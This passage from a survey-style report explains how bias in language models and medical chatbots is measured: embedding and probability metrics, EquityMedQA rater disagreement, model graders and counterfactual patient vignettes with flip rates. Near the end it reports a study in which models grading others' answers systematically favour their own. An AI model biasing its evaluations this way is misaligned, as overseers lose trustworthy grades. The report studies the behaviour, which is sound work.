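Suppose *s* averages 0.10 for the men's words and −0.08 for the women's, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The score is 0.18 ÷ 0.12 = 1.5, which indicates a strong association between men and surgery. A score of zero would mean no difference.

WEAT suits older models that gave each word a single fixed embedding. In a large language model, a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it. The sentence version, SEAT, therefore puts each word into a bland template such as "This is a surgeon", takes the embedding of the whole sentence, and applies the same formula. The result can depend heavily on the templates and word lists.

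Probability-based metrics ask which text a model finds more likely. CrowS-Pairs is a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other replaces the disadvantaged group with an advantaged one. In one pair, visitors to a "Mexican" or "white" neighbourhood might be forced to buy drugs. The tester hides one of the shared words at a time, records the probability the model gives to the correct word, and adds up the logarithms:

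score(*S*) = Σ log P(*u* | the rest of *S*), for each word *u* that both sentences share.

This sum is a pseudo-log-likelihood, which approximates how likely the sentence is under the model. It leaves out the identity words, so a sentence cannot score higher merely because its identity word, such as "white", is common. If a pair shared only two words, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 in the stereotyped sentence and 0.5 and 0.1 in the other, the scores would be log 0.10 = −2.3 and log 0.05 = −3.0, so the model would be counted as preferring the stereotype.

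The final result is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 0.5. This ignores the margin, so a model that scored every stereotyped sentence only slightly higher would get the worst possible result. The pairs are also unreliable. Gallegos and colleagues cite a review by Blodgett and others that found unclear stereotypes in nearly half the items across CrowS-Pairs and three similar datasets. The method also needs a model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, whereas chatbots predict each word only from the words before it.

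Generated-text metrics need only the model's replies. The simplest kind counts words. The co-occurrence score for a word *w* is

log [P(*w* | group *i*) ÷ P(*w* | group *j*)].

For the chatbot that suggests anxiety to 30% of women and 10% of men, the score is log(0.3 ÷ 0.1) = 1.1. Equal rates would give a score of zero. The score doesn't depend on how a reply uses the word, so "this is unlikely to be anxiety" counts the same as "this is probably anxiety".

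A second kind uses another model as a classifier, which gives each reply a score *c*, for example for toxicity or sentiment. The tester then compares the averages:

|average *c* for group *i* − average *c* for group *j*|.

Someone testing medical dialogue might train a classifier to score how urgently each reply refers the patient to a doctor. But classifiers have their own biases. Toxicity detectors flag African American English too often, and sentiment classifiers can give negative scores to plain statements about disability or mental illness, which are common in medical conversations.

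The third kind compares replies with a lexicon, a fixed list of words. One such metric, HONEST, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain a word from a list of hurtful terms:

HONEST = completions with a hurtful word ÷ all completions.

A metric based on hurtful words would miss "This is probably stress, so rest at home", which contains no hurtful word but could kill a patient who is having a heart attack.

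The settings that control the randomness and length of replies can change all of these results, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues therefore advise testers to publish their settings and prompts with their scores.

### Why the metric and the dataset are separate

Researchers often use one name for both a set of test cases and the metric they calculate from it. "CrowS-Pairs", for instance, can mean the 1,508 sentence pairs or the score. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish the dataset from the metric. A dataset's structure limits which metrics a tester can apply, but several usually fit. For example, a tester could give a chatbot both sentences in a CrowS-Pairs pair as prompts and compare its replies with a generated-text metric.

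Two metrics can measure different things on the same dataset. BBQ is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about which of two people fits a stereotype. Some questions contain the evidence needed to answer, and in others the right answer is "unknown". From the same answers, a tester can calculate accuracy or a separate bias score that measures how far the errors follow stereotypes.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ was more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. This is likely because poor reasoning alone can lead a model to pick a person instead of "unknown". Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a developer's improving "bias" score may largely reflect better reasoning.

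Desai and colleagues also found that rankings for gender and racial bias within one benchmark agreed more closely than rankings for gender bias across benchmarks. A benchmark's design apparently affected its results more than whether it tested for gender or racial bias. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about bias in general, let alone about bias in triage.

The survey divides datasets into counterfactual inputs and prompts. Counterfactual inputs are sets of sentences that differ only in the social group mentioned. Some have a gap for the model to fill, and others, such as CrowS-Pairs, are complete. Prompts are sentence openings for the model to continue or questions for it to answer. They include BBQ and BOLD, which has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia. A patient's message to a chatbot is a prompt, and it becomes a counterfactual input when the tester writes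 a second version that changes only the patient's social group.

Most medical testers can reach a commercial chatbot only through its text, which rules out many of these metrics.

| Metric | What the tester needs | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT and SEAT | Embeddings | No |
| CrowS-Pairs score | The probability of each hidden word | No |
| Probability of a particular next word or short answer | Probabilities, or many repeated replies | Approximately |
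| Co-occurrence, classifier and lexicon scores | Replies | Yes |
| Invariance of triage advice | Replies to matched cases | Yes |
| Group fairness of error rates | Replies and correct answers | Yes |

A tester who cannot see the probability of an answer can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, but the result is only approximate, as Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) note in *Bias in Language Models*. The estimate improves slowly with more replies. If the true probability is 30%, the typical error is about 8 percentage points with 30 replies and 1.4 points with 1,000.

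### Do scores from inside a model predict its behaviour?

Testing a chatbot's advice takes many cases and someone to judge the replies, so a quick score from inside the model would be valuable if it predicted the results. Gallegos and colleagues advise against relying on such scores alone, because most studies they reviewed found only weak or inconsistent links between the scores and bias in actual tasks. One study found no reliable correlation. But much of that evidence came from word embeddings and small models retrained for a single task, so it is an unreliable guide to modern chatbots.

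Lum and colleagues tested models closer to today's, although these are now old too. They gave seven versions of Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM three short tests of gender stereotypes about jobs, which they call "trick tests", and measured bias from the word probabilities. For more realistic tasks, they had the models write bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises about people in the same jobs. Among the three Llama-2 models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on every trick test. It was least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks, when about three would be expected by chance. Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks.

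Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias after Prompting* that earlier studies found no link between bias inside a model and bias outside it because they measured the two differently. The new study measured both by how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" than when it contains "she". For four open models, the correlation between bias in the word probabilities and bias in the prompted answers was at least 0.94. On questions about other groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

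This is good evidence that prompting does not remove a model's preferences. It does not contradict Lum and colleagues, who asked a different question. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated the gender correlation across 40 occupations within each model, using the same sentences to test its probabilities and its prompted answers. Their result shows that a model that links nursing to women in its probabilities also does so in its answers, but not that the model with the lowest internal score will give the fairest answers on a new task. The size of the bias can also change while the pattern stays the same. When the grammar of a sentence determined who "he" or "she" referred to, bias in the smaller Llama 3 model fell from 28% in its probabilities to 7% in its prompted answers.

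More recent models show a wide gap between what they associate with a group and what they decide. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest an elite or an ordinary background. In one set of prompts, each model divided 100 points among social outcomes, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In another, it scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid.

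Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet the surname made almost no difference to its decisions. In five of the eight models, any effect on decisions was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and hardly any of them favoured elite applicants, so there was little for the associations to predict. The applicants also had clear evidence of merit. A patient's first message to a chatbot is often much vaguer, so stereotypes may have more influence there.

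In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether reducing bias inside a model makes its decisions fairer, which correlations cannot show. They retrained three small open models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. In the Llama model, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then used the models to predict credit risk, employment and income from personal records.

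When the models made these predictions themselves, the difference between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, though often only slightly. Two of the four exceptions were large. For Llama on credit risk, the gap in favourable predictions rose from 5 to 12 percentage points, and the gap in error rates rose from 13 to 24. So changing a model's internals can change its decisions, usually for the better, but a developer would still have to check each use.

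An internal bias may also have an effect only in some situations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how three small open models represent a user's expertise. They found a direction in the models' internal numbers that separates experts' statements from beginners' statements. Stating the user's race, gender or income shifted these numbers along that direction, but race and gender had little effect on the reading level of the answers. The evidence on race and gender is uncertain because the paper's introduction calls the demographic effects significant, while a figure caption reports no significant differences for those two traits.

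Fuentes and Mueller then pushed the models along the direction artificially. The smallest model recommended hiring 50% of job applicants without a push, 75% when pushed towards "expert" and 25% when pushed the other way. The direction therefore affects decisions, but the experiment does not show that a patient's stated gender moves a model far enough to change its decisions. If stated gender did, a chatbot might take one patient's account of her symptoms less seriously than another's, and a reading-level test would not detect it.

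Turning a model's probabilities into a decision can also change the amount of bias. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each option so that other software can act on the top one. Their makers offer them for sorting tasks, including triage. One model, asked to guess who had written a child's phrase that gave no hint of gender, put an average probability of 0.59 on "girl" rather than "boy". Because "girl" was so often the more probable of the two, it was the top choice in 89% of the cases where the model picked one of them.

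In decisions about loans, transplants and visas, small shifts in probability mostly did not change the outcome. Five of the six models slightly favoured women over men, but changing the person's gender altered only 1% to 3.5% of top answers. Havinga concludes that an auditor should assess a model's output in the form the application uses. For a symptom checker that acts on the most likely triage level, that means counting how often it assigns each level.

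A low internal score can also mean that the test missed a bias. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who trains a probe, a simple classifier that looks for gender information in a model's internal numbers. The probe perfectly separates pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", scoring 1.0. With the same model, the score drops to 0.70 on realistic text, where most sentences mention no group, and to 0.55 on a small sample, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. An internal score can suggest where to look for bias in a medical chatbot, but a low score doesn't remove the need to test the chatbot's advice.

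### Limits of the survey

Gallegos and colleagues mainly cover bias in English, and discuss other languages only when covering work on translation and multilingual models. Many of the datasets reflect American society. WinoBias, for example, takes its gender stereotypes about jobs from US labour statistics. None of the 23 datasets in the survey's main table is a collection of patient cases, so a hospital in Java, or anywhere else, could use the survey's definitions but would have to write its own cases.

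The survey also includes only "closed-form" metrics, which a tester can calculate with a formula. These are easy to compare and repeat, but the restriction excludes methods that depend on an expert's judgement. For example, a doctor might notice that a chatbot recommended a painkiller without asking whether the patient was pregnant. None of the survey's text metrics would flag the chatbot's reply, because it contains no hurtful words, its tone is friendly, and every sentence may be true.

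## Medical categories of harm and who grades them

Google researchers designed a medical test that relies on expert judgement, which the 2023 survey's formulas leave out. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues had physicians, health equity experts and members of the public read a model's answers to medical questions and report any bias they saw. The toolbox contains a list of six kinds of bias, three rubrics (written criteria for grading answers) and seven sets of questions likely to provoke biased answers.

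### Six dimensions of bias

In earlier tests of Google's medical models, physicians filled in a twelve-item form with only one item on demographic bias. Pfohl and colleagues wanted more detail, so they started from a general list of harms that the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, a group of nine American experts in fields such as law, public education and medicine, was already developing. They compare that list to Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 paper on sociotechnical evaluation, so the medical list is related to the 2022 taxonomy but not directly derived from it.

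The nine experts listed ways a medical chatbot might help or hurt people, discussed which communities would be most vulnerable, and looked for harms that the general list had missed. Five physicians from the US, the UK and India tried out a draft on six provocative questions. The researchers also read answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's 2023 medical model, and noticed that it sometimes failed to object to a prejudiced question, so they made this a separate dimension. After a pilot study, they also split one dimension into two, one for inaccurate answers and one for answers that leave people out.

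| Dimension | Example from Pfohl and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | An answer about joint health with the false claim that young people face no risk of joint conditions |
| Not inclusive | An answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth |
| Stereotypical language | An answer about a "strong" patient who wants an unmedicated birth that uses a stereotypical term for people of her group |
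| Omits structural causes | An answer about cancer deaths that mentions a group's late diagnoses but not its poorer access to care |
| Fails to challenge a biased premise | An answer about heart disease that repeats, or lets stand, a derogatory stereotype in the question |
| Could withhold opportunities, resources or information | A good answer about malaria symptoms for one group, and a poor answer or a refusal for another |

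The next table matches these dimensions with the closest entries in the two general lists. The matches are loose because the general lists cover any use of a language model, while the medical one covers only answers to health questions.

| Medical dimension | 2022 taxonomy | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | Lower performance for some languages and groups | Disparate system performance; misrepresentation |
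| Not inclusive | Exclusionary norms | Exclusionary norms; erasure |
| Stereotypical language | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language | Stereotyping; derogatory language; toxicity |
| Omits structural causes | None | None |
| Fails to challenge a biased premise | None | None |
| Could withhold opportunities, resources or information | Unfair discrimination; unequal access to the benefits | Direct and indirect discrimination |
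| None | Misinformation that harms everyone alike; privacy leaks; overreliance | None |

Neither general list has an entry for omitting structural causes. Suppose a patient asks why so many people in her community die of cancer, and a chatbot answers that doctors there tend to find tumours late. The answer is true and contains no stereotype, but it leaves out reasons such as the cost of screening or the distance to a clinic. She may conclude that her neighbours neglect their health, and she won't learn where to get a free scan. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) count missing critical information as a possible cause of harm, but only as a form of misinformation.

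Both general lists also omit failure to challenge a biased premise. They mostly describe prejudice that the model introduces, rather than prejudice that the user introduces and the model accepts. The Do-Not-Answer dataset includes questions that state a prejudice and invite agreement, so general testers had looked for this behaviour but had not given it its own category.

The medical list doesn't divide harms into representational and allocational ones, so it avoids the 2023 survey's problem of classifying poor performance as a representational harm. A rater can mark a missed infection both as inaccurate for some groups and as likely to deprive them of treatment. The list covers only bias, so it excludes a wrong dosage that a chatbot gives to every patient, even though that error is dangerous.

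### How three reviews sort medical bias

Reviewers of the medical literature have not adopted these six dimensions. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, sorted 38 studies into allocational harm, representational harm and performance disparities. This separates poor performance from portrayal, but the reviewers used "performance disparities" for everything that fitted neither of the other categories, so it could include both a missed diagnosis and a leaflet that is slightly harder to read. They also recorded whether each bias came from the data, the model or the way people used it after release, though none of the studies examined bias that arises after release.

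Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, sorted 24 studies by the group affected. This shows which groups researchers have studied, but it puts very different harms in the same category. For example, a missed heart scan and a reference letter that calls a woman warm but not ambitious would both count as gender bias. Several of the studies, including one on reference letters, did not involve patients.

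Omar and colleagues report that 22 of the 24 studies found bias, including 10 of the 11 that looked at race or ethnicity. Their table does not quite support the second figure, since it lists two of those 11 as finding no significant racial bias and a third as finding none in diagnosis. They also warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published, so the share of studies that find bias is not a reliable measure of how common bias is.

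*Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* (2025) organises 55 studies by medical task and clinical specialty. It also lists six causes of bias: biased labels in the training data, too few examples from minorities, differences in language and culture, evaluation based only on averages, training on feedback from an unrepresentative group of people, and use in settings unlike those in the training data. The list helps a developer decide what to fix, but it is less useful to a tester because any of these causes could produce any of the six kinds of biased answer.

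A tester can combine these schemes, using Omar and colleagues' categories to choose which identities to vary, the 55-study survey's categories to choose which tasks to try, and Google's dimensions to decide what to look for in the replies.

### Questions written to provoke bias

Ordinary health questions may rarely bring out bias, so Pfohl and colleagues assembled EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 examples that are more likely to do so. One of its seven datasets has 182 openly hostile or muddled queries, such as "how can i learn to detect breast cancer in gay men". Another has 300 well-meant questions about health disparities in the US. In one of these, a patient from a low-income family is coughing up blood and asks how to get screened for lung cancer without insurance. A third dataset has 106 questions about tropical diseases, each based on an invented patient in a place where the disease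 is common.

Two datasets are based on 121 questions that Med-PaLM 2 had answered in a way that at least one of three physicians called biased. People wrote 150 new questions based on these, and Med-PaLM 2 generated 3,558 more, for example by making a question harder or rewriting it as if the user believed medical misinformation. The last two datasets consist of pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's identity or another detail, such as location. People wrote 123 pairs, and Med-PaLM 2 generated 200.

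The collection is less varied than its size suggests, since the 3,558 generated questions make up 77% of it and all descend from the same 121. A model can easily generate many test cases, but in this study raters generally reported less bias in answers to machine-written questions than in answers to questions that people wrote.

Each of the three rubrics suits a different comparison. With the *independent* rubric, a rater reads one answer, rates its bias as significant, minor or absent, and ticks the dimensions that apply. With the *pairwise* rubric, the rater picks the more biased of two answers to the same question or declares a tie.

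The *counterfactual* rubric is for paired questions. The rater decides whether the ideal answers would differ, then whether the actual answers do, and then whether the pair of answers shows bias. In one pair, a White woman and a Black man each ask about lowering their risk of breast cancer. The disease is far rarer in men, so identical answers might show bias. The invariance criterion would miss this because it requires the answer to stay the same.

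### Same answers, different verdicts

Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts (five of whom also had medical training) and 262 American consumers produced 17,099 ratings. The model was Med-PaLM 2, so the bias rates are out of date, but the disagreements between raters still matter to anyone who uses people as graders.

Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to the EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of answers to ordinary consumer health questions, so the provocative questions did elicit more bias. But the 12.6% is not an estimate of how often patients would encounter bias, because few patients ask questions like these.

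Physicians reported a similar rate on EquityMedQA, 14.1%. But the two groups disagreed sharply about the answers to a set of 240 questions, of which 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 came from the hostile dataset. At least three people in each group rated most of these answers, and the consumers rated them too.

| Raters | Ratings that reported bias | Answers that a majority called biased | Krippendorff's alpha |
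|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 22.0% | 8.0% | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 42.9% | 21.0% | 0.02 |

A tester could thus report a bias rate below 2% or above 40% for the same model, depending on who reads the answers and whether a majority has to agree. Physicians reported more bias than equity experts in answers to the ordinary consumer questions, so equity experts were not always the stricter group. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations and equity experts for social ones. Consumers may bring a wider range of experience, or they may report bias to be safe when they lack the expertise to judge. The study cannot show which group was right because it had no correct answers to compare the ratings with.

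Consumers' ratings also varied by age and race. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for people aged 65 and over. Black participants reported bias in 59% of their ratings and White participants in 37%, a difference that remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. A panel of older White raters would probably have reported much less bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers.

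Raters within a group hardly agreed on which answers were biased. Krippendorff's alpha, in the table's last column, measures agreement beyond chance:

alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Two physicians gave the same verdict about 87% of the time, which sounds good. But each of them reported bias in only 7.8% of cases, and two people who did so at random would agree with a probability of

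0.078² + 0.922² = 0.856.

Alpha is therefore (0.869 − 0.856) ÷ (1 − 0.856) = 0.09. The physicians agreed mainly because each of them usually answered "no bias". Another measure, Randolph's kappa, assumes that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%, and gives the same physicians a respectable 0.74. A reader who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge how much the physicians agreed.

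Ratings with low agreement can still be useful because people with different experience may notice different problems, but low agreement makes majority voting risky. When the researchers asked Med-PaLM 2 about skin thickness, it repeated the false claim that thickness differs by race. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts reported bias, so a majority vote would have passed the answer. Raters spent a median of about a minute on each item, and Pfohl and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made them miss problems.

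Experts using the counterfactual rubric disagreed about the more basic question of whether two patients should ideally get different answers. Physicians agreed only modestly (alpha of 0.28), and equity experts agreed no more than expected by chance (−0.07). If experts cannot agree on when answers should differ, they will also struggle to agree on when a difference is unfair.

The pairwise rubric may be better at showing whether a new model has improved. On the ordinary consumer questions, equity experts found Med-PaLM 2 less biased than its predecessor in 19.3% of comparisons and more biased in 2.0%. But physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2 in only 2.9% of comparisons and its predecessor in 1.1%, and called nearly all the rest ties.

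### When the grader is a model

At a minute each, 17,099 ratings take about 285 hours. Many testers therefore use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used one. In 36 of them, the grader was one of OpenAI's GPT models. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, 36 did not test the grader for any kind of bias, and only one assessed demographic bias.

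Results from HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, make a reasonable case for model graders. Agreement between models and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement between physicians was hardly better, at 0.57 to 0.73. If physicians disagree with each other this much, a model that disagrees with them equally often may be an acceptable substitute. Li and colleagues object that agreement cannot reveal errors that a grader shares with the model it grades. For example, a GPT model that has never learned how a rash looks on dark skin will not penalize another GPT model for missing it.

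Replacing one grader with another can reverse a result. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models answer mental health questions from invented patients. Three small graders then labeled whether each answer suggested managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting tests or seeing a specialist. Their average agreement was only 0.118 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. The Llama grader marked nearly every answer as recommending both home care and a visit, while the OLMo and Qwen graders were much stricter.

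In one set of answers to patients who wrote simply, OLMo detected more advice to see a clinician when the patients gave few details than when they gave many, while Qwen detected less. Both differences were statistically significant, so they were unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that either grader was right. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in treatment advice by race or gender with any grader.

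Larger models agree with each other only slightly more when they grade answers. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 women's health questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both grading the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The two graders chose the same label 52% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24, yet ranked the 22 models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). Errors on single answers partly cancel out when averaged over many. Two graders can therefore be good enough to rank chatbots but unreliable for judging whether a particular patient got a worse answer.

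Model graders also favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared how different graders ranked the same answer:

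self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model.

A model that ranks its own answer third when the other models rank it fourth on average scores +1. The average score was +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, from +0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference (+1.26). Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 on the same questions, so hiding names does little to prevent it. The graders probably respond to a familiar style. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient.

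Ansari and colleagues measured preferences about clinical quality, not bias, and physicians have not finished checking the rankings. Still, a hospital that compares chatbots for fairness should be wary of a grader from one of the competitors. Self-preference should matter less when a tester compares one chatbot's answers to women and men, because the grader would favour both sets about equally. Length is a greater worry in that comparison. Doubling an answer's length improved its rank by about 1.3 places, so a grader might mark a chatbot down for writing shorter replies to women even if the advice was just as good.

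### Why grading more answers may not help

Model graders make it possible to score thousands of replies, which reduces random error but not a grader's consistent mistakes. Suppose a grader looks for under-triage, catches 60% of the real cases, and wrongly flags 10% of the sound replies. If the true rate is *p*, then

reported rate = 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

The chatbot under-triages 18% of group A and 27% of group B, but the grader reports 19.0% and 23.5%. This halves the measured gap from 9 points to 4.5, even though the grader treats both groups alike.

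Suppose the grader catches only 40% of the cases in group B, perhaps because it makes more mistakes with that group's dialect. The reported rate for group B drops to 18.1%, so the group with worse care appears to get slightly better care. Grading more replies would not correct this. The tester would need physicians to check a sample from each group to learn how often the grader errs in each.

Li and colleagues recommend testing the grader with equivalent cases that differ only in the patient's identity. Like Liu and colleagues, they also favour using graders from several model families, which helps unless all the graders miss the same thing. In *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, Adiba and Beheshti (2025) warn that model graders may miss bias that is implicit or depends on a combination of traits, such as age and location.

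### Do health benchmarks score equity?

HealthBench is one of the best-known tests of medical chatbots. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to develop the test's 5,000 conversations, and that the physicians wrote the grading rubrics. According to Maurya and colleagues, those rubrics contain no criteria for health equity.

Global health is the closest of HealthBench's seven themes to a test of equity. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it as testing whether a model adapts its advice to local resources, norms and diseases. This matters because advice to get an MRI scan is useless where there is no scanner. But the theme doesn't test whether a model would treat patients from different groups at the same clinic equally well, so a high HealthBench score is not evidence of fairness between groups.

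Some other benchmarks do cover equity. MedHELM was the only study in Li and colleagues' review that assessed demographic bias. Two of WHBench's 23 criteria concern equity: avoiding biased language and considering social conditions such as poverty or lack of insurance. Maurya and colleagues believe this is the first equity dimension in a medical benchmark for language models, though EquityMedQA and its rubrics appeared two years earlier.

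The 22 models' pass rates ranged from 78% to 93% on the criterion for biased language, but only from 0.7% to 19% on the one for social conditions. A test for offensive or stereotyped wording alone would have made them look fairly good. Models in March 2026 were weakest on something close to the omission of structural causes, a harm that neither general list includes.

The low scores partly reflect how WHBench grades answers. An answer fails any criterion it doesn't clearly meet, and many of the 47 questions, such as how vaginal pH changes with age, give little reason to discuss poverty. Only four questions specifically target equity. A model that discussed social conditions in those four and nowhere else would pass 8.5% of the time, well within the observed range.

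The two graders agreed on 91.7% of equity verdicts, but their kappa was 0.15, the lowest for any category. As with Google's physicians, most of the agreement probably came from giving the same verdict nearly every time. WHBench also instructed the models not to ask clarifying questions, so none of them could find out whether a patient could afford the treatment it recommended.

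## How a counterfactual patient test works and how to read it

A counterfactual patient test checks whether a model gives different advice to patients from different groups. The tester gives the model the same case several times, changing only the patient's identity, and compares the answers. The idea comes from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers sent employers matching CVs under names that suggested different races.

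Replies also vary by chance, so the tester has to measure that variation before reading a difference as bias.

### From a written case to a flip rate

The tester starts with a set of vignettes, which are short written patient cases, and keeps the clinical text, including symptoms, test results and history, identical in every version of a case. The text must also leave the model something to judge. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and asked four models how bad the pain was. Two models returned the stated number every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of replies. A model that copies the rating will give every version of a case the same score, so the researchers removed the ratings before the main test.

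Next, the tester chooses the identities to compare and a cue, the words that signal identity, such as a label, a name or a dialect. Nothing else should change with the cue. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes FairMedAgent, a program for testing models that handle a case in several steps. An early version added "with limited English proficiency" to some patients' descriptions and nothing to the others, so those descriptions were also longer. The corrected version adds either "full English" or "limited English" to every patient's description.

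*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) had a related problem. Its software added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to the start of each exam question, and gave the patient's age as 45 if the question did not open with an age. A case about a newborn could therefore begin by describing a 45-year-old. If the answer changed, the age might be the reason.

The tester then runs every version in a fresh conversation and converts each reply into a decision. FairMedAgent takes each case through triage, tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation, and records six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe any opioid. Some decisions don't fit a yes-or-no format well. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a related benchmark, had models decide whether to escalate a patient's care, and a clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage assigns priorities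 and does not reject anyone.

The last step is to compare decisions. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when the patient's identity changes:

flip rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ 1[*y*(*v*, A) ≠ *y*(*v*, B)].

Here *N* is the number of cases, *y*(*v*, A) is the decision on case *v* for identity A, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. If changing the patient's identity changes the admission decision in 12 of 100 cases, the flip rate is 12%.

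In the exam-question study, adding an identity sentence changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. These changes are hard to interpret as bias. The comparison version had no identity sentence, so some answers may have changed simply because a sentence was added, and others by chance.

### What changing a word can show

This kind of test shows whether a model reacts to a word. A causal counterfactual also requires knowing what would have happened to this patient if she had belonged to another group. She might have had different insurance, a different medical history and different notes from earlier doctors, and she might have described her pain in other words. The test holds all of this constant, so it cannot detect harm that arises through these differences. The chatbot that under-triaged patients who felt "heavy and worn out" could therefore pass a test of invariance. Bellibatlu and colleagues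 accept this limit and say that a null result on their explicit labels would provide no evidence about signals such as names or postcodes.

The opposite error is also possible, because a new word can change an answer for reasons unrelated to race or sex. FairMedAgent includes one version with an irrelevant detail (eye colour) and another with an invented nationality, to measure how the model reacts to a rare word. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a demographic difference as credible only to the extent that it exceeds both the differences these controls produce and the difference between two identical runs.

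### The instability floor

The instability floor is the share of cases in which a model's decision changes when the tester runs the same input again. To measure it, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 cases ten times each on a model that the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten runs of a case make 45 pairs. If the model admits the patient in nine of the ten runs, nine of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%.

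Across all 16 cases and six decisions, 374 of 4,320 pairs of repeated answers disagreed, a noise floor of 8.7%. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for when such caution was appropriate, so the higher figure may partly reflect a vague question. All the disagreements came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. In the other 75, the model gave the same answer all ten times.

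Across six models, the floor for all decisions combined ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a tester has to measure a model's floor rather than guess it from the model's size. A model that makes the same mistake every time has a floor of zero, so a low floor does not show that a model's decisions are correct.

Testers can try to remove the randomness by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. This eliminated the floor for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, and cut the fourth's from 23.8% to 2.7%. But a model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers in about 2% of pairs. Servers process many users' requests together, and small rounding differences between batches can change an answer.

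A test at temperature zero may also misrepresent a product that runs at a higher temperature. Suppose changing a patient's identity lowers the probability of admission from 0.51 to 0.49. A model that samples its yes-or-no answer from these probabilities treats the two patients almost alike. At temperature zero, the model always picks the more probable answer, so it admits the first patient and sends the second home. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise testing at the temperature the deployed product uses.

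The researchers' pilot shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a finding. Changing a privately insured White man into a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions, but 5 of 24 also flipped when nothing was changed. The pilot had only four cases, and a reworded prompt spoiled part of the comparison, so the researchers draw no conclusion about bias.

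### Why a real disparity barely moves the flip rate

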